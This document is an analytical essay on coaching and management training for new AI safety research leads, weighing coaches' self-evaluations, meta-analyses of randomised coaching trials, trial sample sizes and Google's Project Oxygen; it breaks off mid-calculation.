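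The *High Impact Leadership Coaching Program* put five to ten founders and senior directors in a group led by Parag Prasad, an executive coach with 16 years' experience. Participants met every other week for six months, tried out management practices in their own organisations, and compared results. The programme excluded mid-level managers because participants needed the authority to change a whole organisation, so most team leads would not have qualified.

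Tee Barnett, a coach who once ran the nonprofit Rethink Charity, has trained nine other coaches and matched them with clients. Each client could have free introductory calls with up to three of the coaches. Only one of the nine listed becoming a manager as a speciality, and that coach was not accepting new clients.

Some coaches work with more senior people. Charlie Awbery's *Advisory partnerships* offers a small number of AI researchers and technology founders a mixture of strategy, psychotherapy and Buddhist practice. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman’s Career Coach Teaches AI Bosses ‘Emotional Clarity’* (2026), OpenAI sends a car for the executive coach Joe Hudson every other week.

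**Productivity coaching.** Bye is the best-documented example. In *Apply for Productivity Coaching and AI Alignment Mentorship*, an alignment researcher who had trained as a therapist also offered newcomers free sessions. One reader asked whether this meant coaching or research supervision.

In *Offer Team Conflict Counseling for AI Safety Orgs*, Severin offers to facilitate meetings of a whole team, mediate between two people, or coach one person in a dispute. A mediator stays neutral and doesn't impose a solution, which is hard for a lead who is part of the conflict or has to decide who is right. Severin also runs training in giving feedback, which a team could use before a conflict starts.

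| Service | Price | Last known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | £1,259 for six hours, with discounts of 25% to 100% | Early 2025 |
| *High Impact Leadership Coaching Program* | Pay what you want; £50 a session suggested | Started in October 2023 |
| Barnett's trainees | $50 to $100 an hour for the first three months | Unclear |
| Awbery | Monthly fee, not published | April 2026 |
| Bye | $200 for 50 minutes, less for people who can't afford it | July 2025 |
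| Severin | €10 to €100 an hour | Unclear |

Few services aimed at AI safety teams were clearly running in 2026. *Advisors*, a directory for people who want to contribute to AI safety, had 19 active entries in March 2026, 15 of them under career advice. One of the other four, Sync Coaching, was the only entry that mentioned how teams work together. It offers a trained counsellor's help with team cohesion and personal effectiveness. The directory covers advisers who offer free calls, so it may omit paid coaches who are still taking clients.

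### Barnett's trial with a dozen leaders

Between November 2021 and February 2022, Barnett gave leaders of effective altruism organisations free coaching and asked them what it was worth. He argued that coaches in the movement got clients mainly through private recommendations and varied widely in quality, and that almost all the evidence about their value was anecdotal. He wanted to test his own work more rigorously and hoped to persuade funders to pay for a vetted network of coaches and therapists.

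He planned 15 trials and got usable answers from 12. Of the other three, one never began and one ended early. He excluded the third because he had also referred that client to a second coach and couldn't tell whose help the client was rating. Nearly all the leaders had four sessions, and the leaders averaged about six and a half hours of coaching each. The trials cost about $27,000, paid by independent donors.

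Leaders most often valued help with how their personal lives and work affected each other. Some examples would be familiar to any new team lead, such as learning to care more about the group's output than their own. One leader changed their approach to an important conversation with an employee and dropped a plan that the coaching had shown was likely to fail. Barnett thought the sessions were most useful for difficulties with people of equal or higher status, such as funders and co-founders. Coachees also told him things they couldn't tell anybody involved.

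#### What the coaching was worth

The survey asked leaders how large a cash grant would be worth as much to them as the coaching. It then asked how much they would have paid for the coaching themselves if they earned two to five times more.

| | Median | Mean | Median per hour | Mean per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent grant | $2,000 | $5,879 | $323 | $863 |
| Own money, on a higher income | $1,700 | $2,619 | $264 | $395 |

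Twelve leaders received six and a half hours of coaching each, or about 78 hours in total. The coaching cost about $350 an hour, or $2,250 per leader. The median leader valued it at slightly less than $2,250, while the mean valuation was more than twice the cost.

The mean is so much higher because a few leaders gave very large answers. Valuations ranged from $350 to $30,000, and the highest makes up over 40% of the total. Without it, the mean falls to about $3,700. Leaders also estimated how much more they had accomplished in the past month because of the coaching. The median was 5% and the mean 13%, but the mean falls below 8% without one leader's answer of 75%.

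The mean stays above the cost even without the largest answer, so the trial looks worthwhile if the other high answers are accurate. Coaching may well be worth little to most leaders and a great deal to one it helps avoid a serious mistake, but a sample of 12 is too small to show how common such cases are.

The median result looks close to break-even in hours too. A gain of 5% on a 160-hour month is eight hours, and the sessions took six and a half, so the typical leader saved much time only if the gain lasted well beyond a month. Leaders filled in the survey between a couple of days and three weeks after their last session, which was too early to show whether the gain lasted that long. When a reader asked, Barnett said he was more comfortable claiming that coaching was valuable while it was going on than predicting what would happen afterwards.

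The $350 an hour probably overstates what regular coaching would cost. Barnett says he can coach for at most 25 to 30 hours a week, so 78 hours is about three weeks' work for a fully booked coach. The $27,000 supported four months of work, which also included designing and running the trial. At Bye's 2025 rate, six and a half hours would cost about $1,550, less than the median valuation. However, the few leaders who answered an optional question about what they would pay per hour gave a median of $150, and none named a higher figure.

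#### Why the results are weak evidence

The coach designed the survey, collected the answers and had to chase people for them. The participants had received a gift from him and may have wanted to be kind. Nobody reported a gain in output smaller than 3%, which is suspicious because four sessions would probably not help all 12 busy people. One participant worked at Rethink Priorities, which grew out of the charity Barnett co-founded.

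The trial had no comparison group, and Barnett didn't ask the people the leaders managed whether anything had changed. It also provides little evidence about AI safety in particular. Most of the nine participants Barnett names came from organisations working on global health, charitable giving, wellbeing and research into other causes, though at least one, from Nonlinear, had a link to AI safety.

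Barnett acknowledges much of this. He says he doesn't take the valuations literally and advises readers not to anchor on them. He thinks a question about productivity may not suit his kind of coaching, and that "the past month" was an arbitrary period. He concedes that a trial that went well may not justify the claim that coaching could be profoundly important for the movement. He also prepared less for the sessions than he would have liked, and set emotional goals that were too ambitious for one or two people. He thinks the best argument that coaching might only seem valuable is that people who badly want to improve can convince themselves they are improving.

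Whether the leaders went on to pay for more coaching is better evidence of its worth to them than their valuations are. Ten of the 12 said they would like to continue with a paid arrangement, though only four were interested in paying the full price. By early April 2022, six had begun paid sessions, some of them subsidised.

### Bye's evaluations of her own coaching

Bye's 2019 evaluation of her first year and a half of coaching is more relevant to AI safety, because about half of her clients at the time worked on existential risks, mainly AI safety and policy. They included staff at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But most came for help with their own productivity, and her surveys don't separate team leads from other clients.

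In Bye's *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*, clients valued four sessions at an average of $6,857, up from $1,522 in the 2019 evaluation. The median rose much less, from $800 to $1,000. Answers in the later survey ranged from $80 to $100,000, and the single highest answer made up about a quarter of the total. One very large answer also raised the average in MATS's 2023 coaching survey.

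Clients gave a much lower figure, $774 on average, for what they would have paid for four sessions themselves. Only 22 people answered that question, against 59 for the grant question, so the two groups may differ. Part of the gap is probably real, though, because coaching that helps someone do more useful research mostly benefits the research and adds little to their income. Clients may also find it easy to name a large grant when none is actually on offer.

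#### Three doubts about the gains

Bye told a reader that 81% of clients who started in 2018 had filled in a survey, but only 43% of those who started in 2020 had. She had put less effort into reminding people, and warned that the results would look too good if satisfied clients were more likely to reply. This could explain some of the rise in valuations between 2019 and 2020.

Her second doubt is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad spell to be followed by a more normal one. Suppose a researcher usually manages 80 productive hours a month but varies between 60 and 100. If she looks for a coach after a month of 60 hours, she will probably do about 80 the next month whether or not she finds one. If she does find one, she would credit the coach with the extra 20 hours in a survey, not far from the 25 a month that clients reported in 2020. Bye notes that some clients had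 struggled with the same problem for a long time, which makes this explanation less convincing for them.

The third is how long the gains last. In a survey at the start of 2021, current and recent clients reported an average of 26 extra productive hours a month, and those who had stopped at least a month earlier reported 11. These averages come from eight and 14 people, respectively. Some former clients had told Bye that after a year they couldn't remember which things they had learned from her and which they had learned elsewhere.

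A reader suggested that Bye compare her clients with people she had no room to coach. Bye replied that she took on everyone she thought she could help, so no similar group was left uncoached. She could still have created a comparison group by asking a randomly chosen half of her new clients to wait two months, which is a common way to run controlled trials of coaching.

#### Did the benefits exceed the cost?

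In 2019 Bye estimated that a year of her coaching produced at least $720,000 in benefits and cost $370,000 in her time and funding. To calculate the benefits, she subtracted the time clients spent in sessions from the extra hours they reported, then multiplied the result by the value that effective altruism organisations put on their staff's time. She took that value from a survey by 80,000 Hours, who warned that the figures were probably too high. She used the same survey to value her own time, so some of that error should cancel out.

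The error in the clients' hours doesn't cancel out. If the true net gain was half of what Bye calculated, the benefit would fall to $360,000 and the coaching would not cover its cost. She thought the real gain was probably smaller than reported, and that anything from no net value to ten times the investment was possible. But her estimate leaves out better prioritisation, which she considers the main benefit. Her clients agreed, and in the later survey they mentioned prioritisation more than twice as often as working more.

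A coach could also do the most damage by influencing a client's priorities. Bye acknowledges this risk but thinks she is unlikely to make people's priorities worse. The risk is greater with a team lead, whose choices direct the work of four or five people. A coach who doesn't understand alignment could encourage the lead to drop the slow, uncertain project that matters most because the others are easier to turn into weekly goals.

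The organiser of the *High Impact Leadership Coaching Program* had a related worry, that a coach can produce moments of epiphany instead of better performance. The organiser hoped to guard against this by having participants' employees rate their management before and after the programme. These ratings are a better measure than asking the lead, and they would also suit an alignment team, whose members can say within weeks whether their one-to-ones have improved, long before any papers appear.

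### Who pays, and why some funders don't

Clients, their employers and charitable funds have all paid for this coaching. In 2018 Bye received about $40,000 in grants and $30,000 from clients. Four in five of her clients had a subsidy, and those who paid the full $125 a session were as likely as subsidized clients to continue after the first four sessions. By the end of 2020, Bye had arrangements to coach staff at several employers, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). On her website in 2025, she thanked the charitable funds for supporting her "in the early days", which suggests that she no longer relied on them.

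One of these funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Its *August 2019* (2019) records a $23,000 grant to Bye, one of 13 grants in that round. While explaining another grant, to an organisation for British civil servants, fund manager Helen Toner wrote that she saw promise in coaching and mentoring for specialised groups, but said that the fund's managers hadn't discussed the point.

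The main argument against paying for leaders' coaching, which Barnett says he heard several times, is that the most skilled people in the movement already have plenty of funding and would buy coaching themselves if it were worth it. Barnett replied that leaders may not know what coaching can do for them, or may fear that colleagues will judge them for spending money on it. He also disagreed that the best people were well funded. Some participants told him they had never thought of themselves as candidates for coaching, or that the cost had put them off.

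His reply gives a funder a reason to pay for a leader's first few sessions, but less reason to keep paying once the leader knows what coaching provides. Even the first session may not need a grant, since *Why Every EA Should Work with a Coach* claims that nearly every coach in effective altruism offers it free. Long subsidies make most sense for independent researchers and people at very small nonprofits, who have no employer to bill.

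Jared Lucas proposed *Transformational Coaching for AI Alignment Researchers* on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. Lucas asked for money to give three months of coaching each to 15 to 20 alignment researchers without support from an organisation, to reduce burnout and keep people in the field. The proposal raised no money and received no comments.

Most donors may never have read the proposal, so their silence doesn't show that they reject coaching. The proposal also gave them little to judge it by, since Lucas had coached 20 people in three years and planned to measure results through feedback and testimonials. The method's description, which included "deep metaphysical inquiry", may have put off donors who wanted something more practical. Barnett had trouble with institutional funders too, and thinks they rely too heavily on their own experiences of coaching and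 on what they already think of the coach.

Employers have the clearest reason to pay for a new lead's coaching, because they bear the losses if she leads badly. If a team of four loses half its output while its lead is learning, as in the contract calculation, it loses two researcher-days for every working day she spends learning. Twelve sessions with Bye take ten hours and cost $2,400. If Ruth also spends an hour or two reflecting between sessions, as Glass recommends, the coaching takes up to four working days of her time. The fee equals about four more days' pay for a researcher earning $150,000 a year.

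Coaching would therefore pay for itself if it made Ruth an effective lead four working days sooner. A research-manager contract would have to save her six weeks to pay for itself. Because coaching costs so little, an employer can reasonably offer it to a lead who wants it, even without good evidence that it works. A funder who wants to pay for coaching across the whole field should ask for better evidence than surveys written by the coaches.

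## What controlled trials of coaching have found

Barnett and Bye had no uncoached comparison group. Outside AI safety, researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of coaching, and several teams have combined them in a *meta-analysis*, an average of many studies that gives more weight to the more precise ones. The trials measure outcomes ranging from stress to surgical skill, so these teams convert each result to an *effect size*, the difference between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores. An effect size of 0.5 means the coached group did half a standard deviation better than the uncoached group.

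### The average effect

*What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching?* (de Haan and Nilsson, 2023) is the largest collection, with 36 randomised trials, 2,528 people and an average effect of 0.59. *The effects of executive coaching on behaviors, attitudes, and personal characteristics* (Nicolau, Candel and colleagues, 2023) included only one-to-one coaching by outside professionals, which is closer to what a new lead would get from someone like Bye. Its 20 studies, with about 2,240 people, gave an average effect of 0.43, but more than half of those people took part in a single study. *A Systematic Literature Review and Bibliometric Analysis of Workplace Coaching* (Jagadeeswari, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) maps the field's topics and authors and doesn't estimate an effect.

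If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.59 means that the average coached person would score higher than 72 of 100 uncoached people. With an effect of 0.43 she would score higher than 67, and if coaching did nothing she would score higher than 50.

The effect of coaching varies a lot between settings. De Haan and Nilsson calculate a prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, of −0.19 to 1.38. Coaching might therefore do slight harm in one organisation and have a very large benefit in another. They had predicted that the whole interval would lie above zero, and they call the prediction clearly supported even though the interval includes zero. The interval from Nicolau and colleagues, −0.05 to 0.92, also just includes zero.

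Some of this variation comes from a loose definition of coaching. The 36 trials include learner drivers, medical students practising stitches, and nurses whose own managers coached them in life-support skills. The nurses' trial has the largest effect, 2.41, but it has little to do with confidential conversations about running a team. The seven groups of leaders, 343 people in total, are much more relevant. Their average effect was 0.54, but the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 1.09.

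The effect size also depends on which outcomes are used. In a 2009 trial, Grant and colleagues asked 41 senior managers about their goals, stress, well-being and resilience. De Haan and Nilsson used one outcome from each trial and recorded an effect of 1.60 for this trial. Nicolau and colleagues averaged across its outcomes and got 0.61.

### Signs of missing trials

Researchers are more likely to publish a trial that finds a benefit, and this *publication bias* inflates the average effect. Small trials are noisy, so some should overestimate the true effect and others should underestimate it. If most of the published small trials overestimate it, some with disappointing results probably went unpublished.

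Both meta-analyses found this lopsided pattern and adjusted for it with a method called trim and fill, which adds imaginary trials to mirror the unusually good ones until the pattern is balanced. De Haan and Nilsson added 16 trials, which lowered their average from 0.59 to 0.32. Nicolau and colleagues added 29 results, which lowered theirs from 0.43 to 0.27.

De Haan (who directs a business school's coaching centre) and Nilsson accept that 0.59 is probably somewhat too high. But Nicolau and colleagues concluded that there was no publication bias, partly because it would take 332 more studies with trivial results to make the average trivial. This conclusion is hard to accept, because their own test detected the pattern and the correction removed more than a third of the effect. The figure of 332 is a reason to think coaching has some effect, but it doesn't show that 0.43 is the right size.

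The corrected figures are rough as well. Small trials could have larger effects for reasons other than missing trials, such as more careful coaches. Some of de Haan and Nilsson's standard errors also look odd. They give the 120-person nurses' trial a standard error of 0.73, about three times what the usual formula gives for a trial of that size. Their test for missing trials depends on these standard errors, so mistakes in them would distort it. An effect of about 0.3 seems a better guess than 0.59, but it is uncertain.

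### Who does the rating

Random assignment prevents keener people from ending up with the coaches, but people can still rate themselves generously after several hours of somebody's attention. In de Haan and Nilsson's data, the effect was 0.62 when coached people rated themselves and 0.29 when direct reports, peers, line managers or other colleagues rated them. They report this gap as statistically significant in their results but as not significant in their discussion. The gap appears to be significant, since the margins of error around the two figures don't overlap. The effect on objective measures such as test scores was 0.89, but de Haan and Nilsson think the nurses' trial raised that figure.

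| Estimate | Effect size | Uncoached people the average coached person would beat, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| De Haan and Nilsson, all outcomes | 0.59 | 72 |
| The same, corrected for missing trials | 0.32 | 63 |
| The same, rated by colleagues only | 0.29 | 61 |
| Nicolau and colleagues, all outcomes | 0.43 | 67 |
| The same, corrected for missing trials | 0.27 | 61 |

Other meta-analyses have instead found larger effects in ratings by others than in self-ratings. *Workplace coaching* (Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 recent papers, not all of them randomised, and found an effect of 0.50 in managers' ratings and 0.41 in self-ratings. *The effectiveness of workplace coaching* pooled 20 studies with 957 people and found the same pattern for performance. These comparisons rest on few studies. Managers may also expect to see an improvement because they know who had a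 coach or arranged the coaching themselves.

A new lead's direct reports are better judges because they attend her one-to-ones, but there is very little evidence from them. Only one study in the collection by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues used ratings from direct reports, and its effect of 0.24 could easily be due to chance. De Haan and Nilsson include a small trial in which subordinates rated how senior managers influenced people, and the effect was 0.15.

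Nicolau and colleagues say that all of their results rest on self-report. The largest effects were on outcomes that resemble the coaching sessions, at 1.28 for planning and openness to new behaviour and 1.32 for reaching one's goals, each from three groups of people. A high score for reaching goals is hardly surprising, because a coach helps somebody choose a goal and checks on it every fortnight before that person reports their progress in a survey. The effect on leadership behaviour was smaller, at 0.44.

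None of the 11 papers measured results for the organisation, such as sales or staff turnover. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence on whether coaching helps a lead build a working team sooner.

The study closest to a new lead's situation is Egan and Song (2005), which de Haan and Nilsson describe but leave out of their average. It followed new managers at a multinational retailer. Line managers rated the 54 who had outside coaches higher than the 49 who didn't, with an effect size of 0.6. But organisational pressures and dropouts had undermined the random assignment. If more committed managers were more likely to keep their coaches, the coached group might have got better ratings anyway. De Haan and Nilsson excluded a second study for the same reason. In that one, 36 German technology entrepreneurs with state-sponsored coaching did no better than 57 others on any measure of their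 ability to survive in business.

### Coaching for researchers

Only one of the 11 papers studied researchers. It had 15 participants, who answered questions about things like sleep and sense of purpose.

Northwestern University has run a larger trial with biomedical PhD students (Thakore, Naffziger-Hirsch and colleagues, 2014, *The Academy for Future Science Faculty*). One cohort joined at the start of the doctorate and another near the end. The team randomly assigned the students in each cohort to coaching or a control group, balancing the groups by race, ethnicity and gender because it wanted to know whether coaching could bring more women and minority scientists into faculty posts.

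The 16 coaches were senior life scientists with a record of developing young researchers. Coaches for the first cohort had a day and a half of training before they started. The programme lasted two to three years, far longer than most workplace coaching, with an annual meeting in person and online contact in between. Students discussed their development plans both in a group and alone with the coach. *A new approach to mentoring for research careers* describes a lighter programme in which each coach has half a day of training and then takes four PhD students and two postdocs for a year.

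Like MATS, Thakore and colleagues wanted coaches because supervisors have little time and also judge the people they supervise. They add that a supervisor needs results for the next grant, which can conflict with letting students practise developing their own ideas. Their 2014 paper describes the design and contains no results. *Career Coaches as a Source of Vicarious Learning*, a study of the same programme, is qualitative, so it can't show whether the coached students did better than the control group.

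Unlike the other trials, the one reported in *Grant writing coaching groups* tracked grant awards, which the researchers looked up in award databases 30 months after the start. The 367 participants, faculty members and postdocs in 76 groups, all received five months of coaching on writing grant proposals. Some groups were then randomly assigned to have access to one-to-one coaching for another 18 months. Groups were also randomly assigned to involve participants' scientific mentors either in a structured way or with no set structure.

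By then, 69% had submitted at least one national application and 32% had won at least one grant. The submission rate was about the same in every version, so the extra 18 months didn't lead more people to apply. Among faculty, structured involvement of the mentor raised the odds of winning an award by 87%. If 25 out of 100 faculty would otherwise have won an award, about 38 would with this involvement. This result comes from one part of the sample, so it needs to be replicated.

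Everyone in the trial was coached, so it can't show whether coaching is better than no coaching. Its outcomes are much more convincing than survey responses, though, because a funder who wasn't trying to please the coach decided who won. The follow-up was also long. Only eight of the 36 trials in de Haan and Nilsson's summary list a later follow-up, and none of those follow-ups goes beyond a year.

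A new lead's nearest equivalent to a scientific mentor is her line manager. If the finding carries over, coaching would work better when the line manager takes part. But Ruth values her coach partly because she can admit things she wouldn't tell her research director. As a compromise, the three of them could agree on the goals at the start, and the sessions could stay private between Ruth and her coach.

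### Coaching for physicians

Like researchers, physicians train for years in a technical subject and often end up responsible for other people's work. Dyrbye and colleagues (2019) assigned 41 physicians to experienced executive coaches and 41 to a comparison group, and measured distress, well-being, career satisfaction and meaning in work. De Haan and Nilsson record an effect of 0.12 for this trial, one of the smallest in their collection, with a margin of error that includes zero. They keep only one outcome from each trial, so the others may have changed more. For a similar trial with 50 physicians, they record an effect of 0.56.

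Results for burnout are better but uneven. *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being* (Kiser, Sterns and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 138 physicians in which the coaches were fellow physicians with professional training. After three months, the coached physicians were less burnt out and more engaged in their work than those who were not coached.

Two larger trials tested four months of online group coaching. *Online Well-Being Group Coaching Program for Women Physician Trainees* reported improvements in every measure of burnout and in impostor syndrome, the feeling of not deserving one's position, among 1,017 women training as physicians. In the *Medical students* trial, which had 390 participants, neither burnout, the main outcome, nor impostor syndrome improved. The students became kinder to themselves, and their flourishing scores rose, though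 the true increase could be close to zero. The results may differ because the trainees had more distress to relieve than the students.

Summaries of such results can make them sound more consistent than they are. *Impact of coaching on physician wellness* reviews 14 studies, five of them randomised, and reports that every quantitative study found coaching effective for at least one outcome. But if a study measures five unrelated outcomes and coaching does nothing, there is a 23% chance that at least one outcome will look significant. *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians*, a meta-analysis, found that coaching reduced emotional exhaustion by 0.24 standard deviations, while its effects on the other two parts of burnout could have been due to chance.

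A less exhausted lead may stay in the job longer, which would help a field short of senior people. These trials don't show that physicians became better at leading others.

### What seems to make coaching work

Many coaches believe that the relationship between coach and client matters most. A 2020 meta-analysis by Graßmann and colleagues found better outcomes where the working relationship was stronger, but the relationship may not be the cause, since people may like their coach because the coaching is going well. De Haan and Nilsson advise coaches to invest in trust and mutual influence, but they didn't compare trials by the quality of the relationship. They infer its importance from other patterns, such as the higher scores that coached people gave themselves, which generous self-rating would explain equally well.

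The evidence on the coach's background is no firmer. The average effect was 0.62 for certified coaches, 0.88 for trained coaches inside the organisation and 0.51 for students acting as coaches, and these differences could all be due to chance. De Haan and Nilsson nevertheless claim in their abstract that qualified coaches have larger effects. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which internal coaches did better than outside ones, which suggests that a larger lab could ask an experienced lead from another team to coach a new one. The physician trial also shows that members of the same profession can learn to coach. None of these trials compared coaches who know the client's field with coaches who don't, a comparison that would help an alignment lead choose between Bye and a former research director.

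All three meta-analyses tested for a link between the number of sessions and the size of the effect, and none found a clear one overall. The trials in de Haan and Nilsson's collection ran from one session to 16, averaging seven, and de Haan and Nilsson suggest that employers could save money by offering between four and eight. This goes a little further than their data, in which each extra session was associated with an effect about 0.04 higher, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance. At that rate, four extra sessions would add 0.16, half the overall effect after the correction for missing trials. People with harder problems may also get more sessions, which would hide some of the benefit of longer coaching. The grant-writing trial assigned the length of coaching at random, so its finding on submissions is better evidence that longer coaching isn't always better, though only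 for one task.

A new lead could reasonably start with four sessions, as Bye's clients do, and continue if they help. Meeting online is probably fine, since Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found no reliable difference between online and face-to-face coaching. Nicolau and colleagues suggest letting people book sessions when they want, to reduce cancellations. MATS's experience with optional coaching is a reason to be careful about this, because ten fellows used half of the hours. A lead who keeps avoiding a hard conversation may also avoid booking a session to discuss it.

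### How many new leads a trial would need

Suppose several AI safety organisations pooled their new leads, gave a random half of them a coach, and asked everybody's direct reports to rate them after six months. With $n$ leads in each group, luck alone makes the gap between the two averages vary by about $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. Researchers usually call a gap significant if it is at least 1.96 times that. They also want a good chance of reaching this threshold when coaching does work, typically 80%, which is called the trial's power. For that, the true effect $d$ has to be higher than the threshold by a further 0.84 times the variation from luck:

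$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

For an effect of 0.5, this gives 63 leads in each group. An exact calculation gives 64, because it accounts for estimating the spread of scores from the data.

| True effect | Leads in each group | Leads in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (de Haan and Nilsson's average) | 47 | 94 |
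| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.29 (ratings by colleagues) | 188 | 376 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 788 |

Nobody publishes a count of new alignment leads. If there were 40 a year, which is a guess, a trial large enough to detect an effect size of 0.5 would take just over three years to recruit. Detecting an effect size of 0.29 would take more than nine years of recruitment, and the job may have changed a great deal by then.

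Organisations could run a smaller trial by rating each lead at the start as well as the end. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would roughly halve the number of leads needed. But a new lead's direct reports can't judge her in her first week, so the first rating would have to wait about a month. The trial could also admit first-time managers from other research nonprofits, who face many of the same problems managing people but fewer of the same problems choosing research questions.

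Even a large trial couldn't settle whether coaching is worth its price, because the price is so low that a very small effect would cover it. By the earlier calculation, coaching pays for itself if it makes a lead effective four working days sooner. In the example of 100 new leads, who needed either six or 12 months to get a team working, the times had a standard deviation of about three months. Four working days is about 0.065 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that small would take roughly 3,700 leads in each group. If the effect of 0.29 from colleagues' ratings applied to the time a lead needs, coaching would save about 18 working days, more than four times the break-even point. That is a big assumption, since a better rating isn't the same as a faster start, but the true saving could be much smaller than 18 days and still be worth more than the coaching costs.

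A funder deciding whether to pay for coaching across the whole field has more reason to want the trial. Most organisations would contribute only one or two leads a year, so to pool their results they would have to agree on the rating questions before the trial started.

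## Manager training inside Google and the AI labs

Large employers can also train their new managers themselves. Google has described in unusual detail how it came to do this. It started from the belief, which many researchers would recognise, that a strong technical team hardly needs a manager.

### Why Google doubted its managers

Many of Google's early engineers saw management as a distraction from designing and debugging software. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had similar doubts. *How Google Sold Its Engineers on Management* (Garvin, 2013) describes how they removed the engineering managers, hoping to recreate the collegial atmosphere of graduate school. The experiment lasted only a few months because too many people went straight to Page with expense reports and personal disputes.

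Google brought back managers but kept their numbers low. By 2013 it had more than 37,000 employees and about 5,000 managers, and some engineering managers had 30 direct reports. One engineer told Garvin that this was deliberate, because a manager can't meddle much in the work of 30 people.

In 2009 a group of Google's statisticians began Project Oxygen, a study of whether managers mattered. They set out to prove that managers made no difference, because they expected engineers to dismiss a few simple correlations and thought a failed attempt to prove the sceptics right would be more persuasive.

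### Comparing high and low scorers

The team began with exit interviews. Teams that were unhappy with their managers lost somewhat more people, but so few people left Google that this explained little, and the difference didn't show that the managers had caused the departures.

The statisticians then gave each manager two scores, one from performance reviews and one from the annual staff survey, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter on each. The raw differences were small, because even the low scorers were doing fairly well. After the team adjusted for other factors, small differences in manager quality mattered. In 2008 the high scorers lost fewer people, and an employee's manager was a better predictor of whether they stayed than their seniority, performance, tenure or promotions. People with high-scoring managers were also happier with their careers and work-life balance.

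This result is partly circular. Google's *Identify what makes a great manager* explains that a manager's quality score came partly from the team's ratings of the manager. A contented team probably rates its manager highly whatever the reason for its contentment, so highly rated managers would tend to have contented teams anyway. The other half of the score, the manager's review, has a similar problem, because a manager whose team gets good results is likely to get a good review.

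A better test is to follow people who change managers, as Lazear and colleagues did at the service company. Google employees performed better after moving from a manager in the bottom quarter to one in the top quarter, according to the World Economic Forum's *The 9 habits of the best managers according to Google’s HR boss* (2015), which draws on a book by Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources. The article doesn't give the size of the gain. If Google measured performance through its own reviews, the new manager may also have influenced the rating.

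### The eight behaviours, and where technical skill ranked

The team then looked for what the best managers did differently. They interviewed high and low scorers without the interviewer or the manager knowing which group the manager was in. They asked, for example, how often the manager discussed careers with each direct report. They also studied thousands of comments from surveys, reviews and nominations for an internal great-manager award. Bryant (2011), in *Google’s Quest to Build a Better Boss*, reports that the team gathered more than 10,000 observations and 400 pages of interview notes, and that people had to read and code the text by hand.

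Google identified eight behaviours of good managers. They coach people well, give the team freedom without micromanaging, and care about its members' success and well-being. They are also productive, communicate and listen, help with careers, have a clear vision for the team, and have enough technical skill to advise it. Bock was at first disappointed that the list was so obvious.

Technical skill ranked last, which was a surprise because Google had always assumed that an engineering manager needed to be at least as expert as the people on the team. Bock told Bryant that expertise mattered but "pales in comparison" with being accessible and making time for people.

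This is weaker evidence against expert leads than it sounds. Google had promoted its engineering managers largely for their technical skill, so nearly all of them had plenty of it. Small differences in skill won't explain much among managers who can all read their team's code, and the data would not have included a manager who couldn't. The sales study had the same limit, so neither study shows how much technical skill an alignment lead needs.

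Google also studied managers in sales and administration, whose technical skills are different. Most of the behaviours on its list concern managing people rather than choosing what to work on. The list has since grown to ten, and Google's *Following the data* (2025) gives the additions as collaborating across the company and making strong decisions. Decision-making is closer to what an alignment lead does when she drops a project, but Google does not say where it ranks.

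### The feedback reports and the courses

In June 2010 Google began asking employees to rate their managers twice a year on specific activities, such as giving useful feedback regularly and making the team's goals clear. Engineers got one version of the survey and business and administrative staff got another. Employees answered on a five-point scale, and a manager's score was the percentage of answers that were "agree" or "strongly agree".

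Each manager received a report that compared their scores with other managers' and included comments from the team and suggestions for improvement. A manager who scored badly on coaching might be recommended a class on giving balanced feedback. Garvin reproduces a fictitious sample for a manager called Jane, who scores 95% overall, compared with 92% for the top quarter and 73% for the bottom quarter. Google urged managers to discuss the report with their teams.

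The surveys showed managers problems they had missed. Stephanie Davis, a sales director, was surprised to learn that one of her reports, whom she saw every day, didn't think they had regular one-to-one meetings. Sebastien Marotte, a vice president with a team of 150, had met his sales targets and received a good review from his manager, but his first survey score was 46%. He went through the comments with a human resources colleague, changed how he communicated, and reached 86% within two more surveys.

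Google built courses around the same behaviours. In the vision class, managers practised writing a vision statement for their own team. In 2011 the company added a two-hour workshop for new managers, called Start Right, and a programme of three two-day modules over six months. It also held panels where high-scoring managers answered questions. New managers received tips by email, along with reminders about courses they hadn't taken.

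Six days is a modest amount of time for a new lead to spend on training. By the earlier estimate of how much time a team of four loses while its lead is learning, the long course would make up for those six days if it made her effective three working days sooner. This leaves out the cost of instructors, which Google can spread over thousands of managers but a small nonprofit can't.

Some managers needed more than a course. Bock told Bryant about a brilliant manager whose team found him bossy and secretive and wanted to leave. Google turned him down for a promotion, told him his style was the reason, and had a staff coach work with him one-to-one. After six months his team grudgingly reported some improvement, and later he got the promotion. The coaching may have helped, but he also had a strong incentive to change because he knew his style had kept him from being promoted.

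### How much the scores can show

Between 2010 and 2012, the typical manager's score rose from 83% to 88%. The weakest managers gained most, with scores in the bottom quarter rising from 70% to 77%, according to the World Economic Forum. Bock had also told Bryant that 75% of the worst managers had improved by a statistically significant amount.

These figures show that Google's employees rated their managers more highly than before, which is useful for a company that wants to know whether staff have noticed any change. But everybody got the survey at about the same time, so there was no comparison group of similar managers without it, and other things also changed at Google over those two years.

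One possible explanation is regression to the mean, which also complicates Bye's coaching surveys. In 2010 the bottom quarter scored 13 points below the typical manager. Some of them were there through bad luck, such as a survey that arrived just after an unpopular reorganisation. If a manager's scores in two surveys have a correlation of $r$, chance alone would raise the bottom quarter by about

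$$13 \times (1 - r)$$

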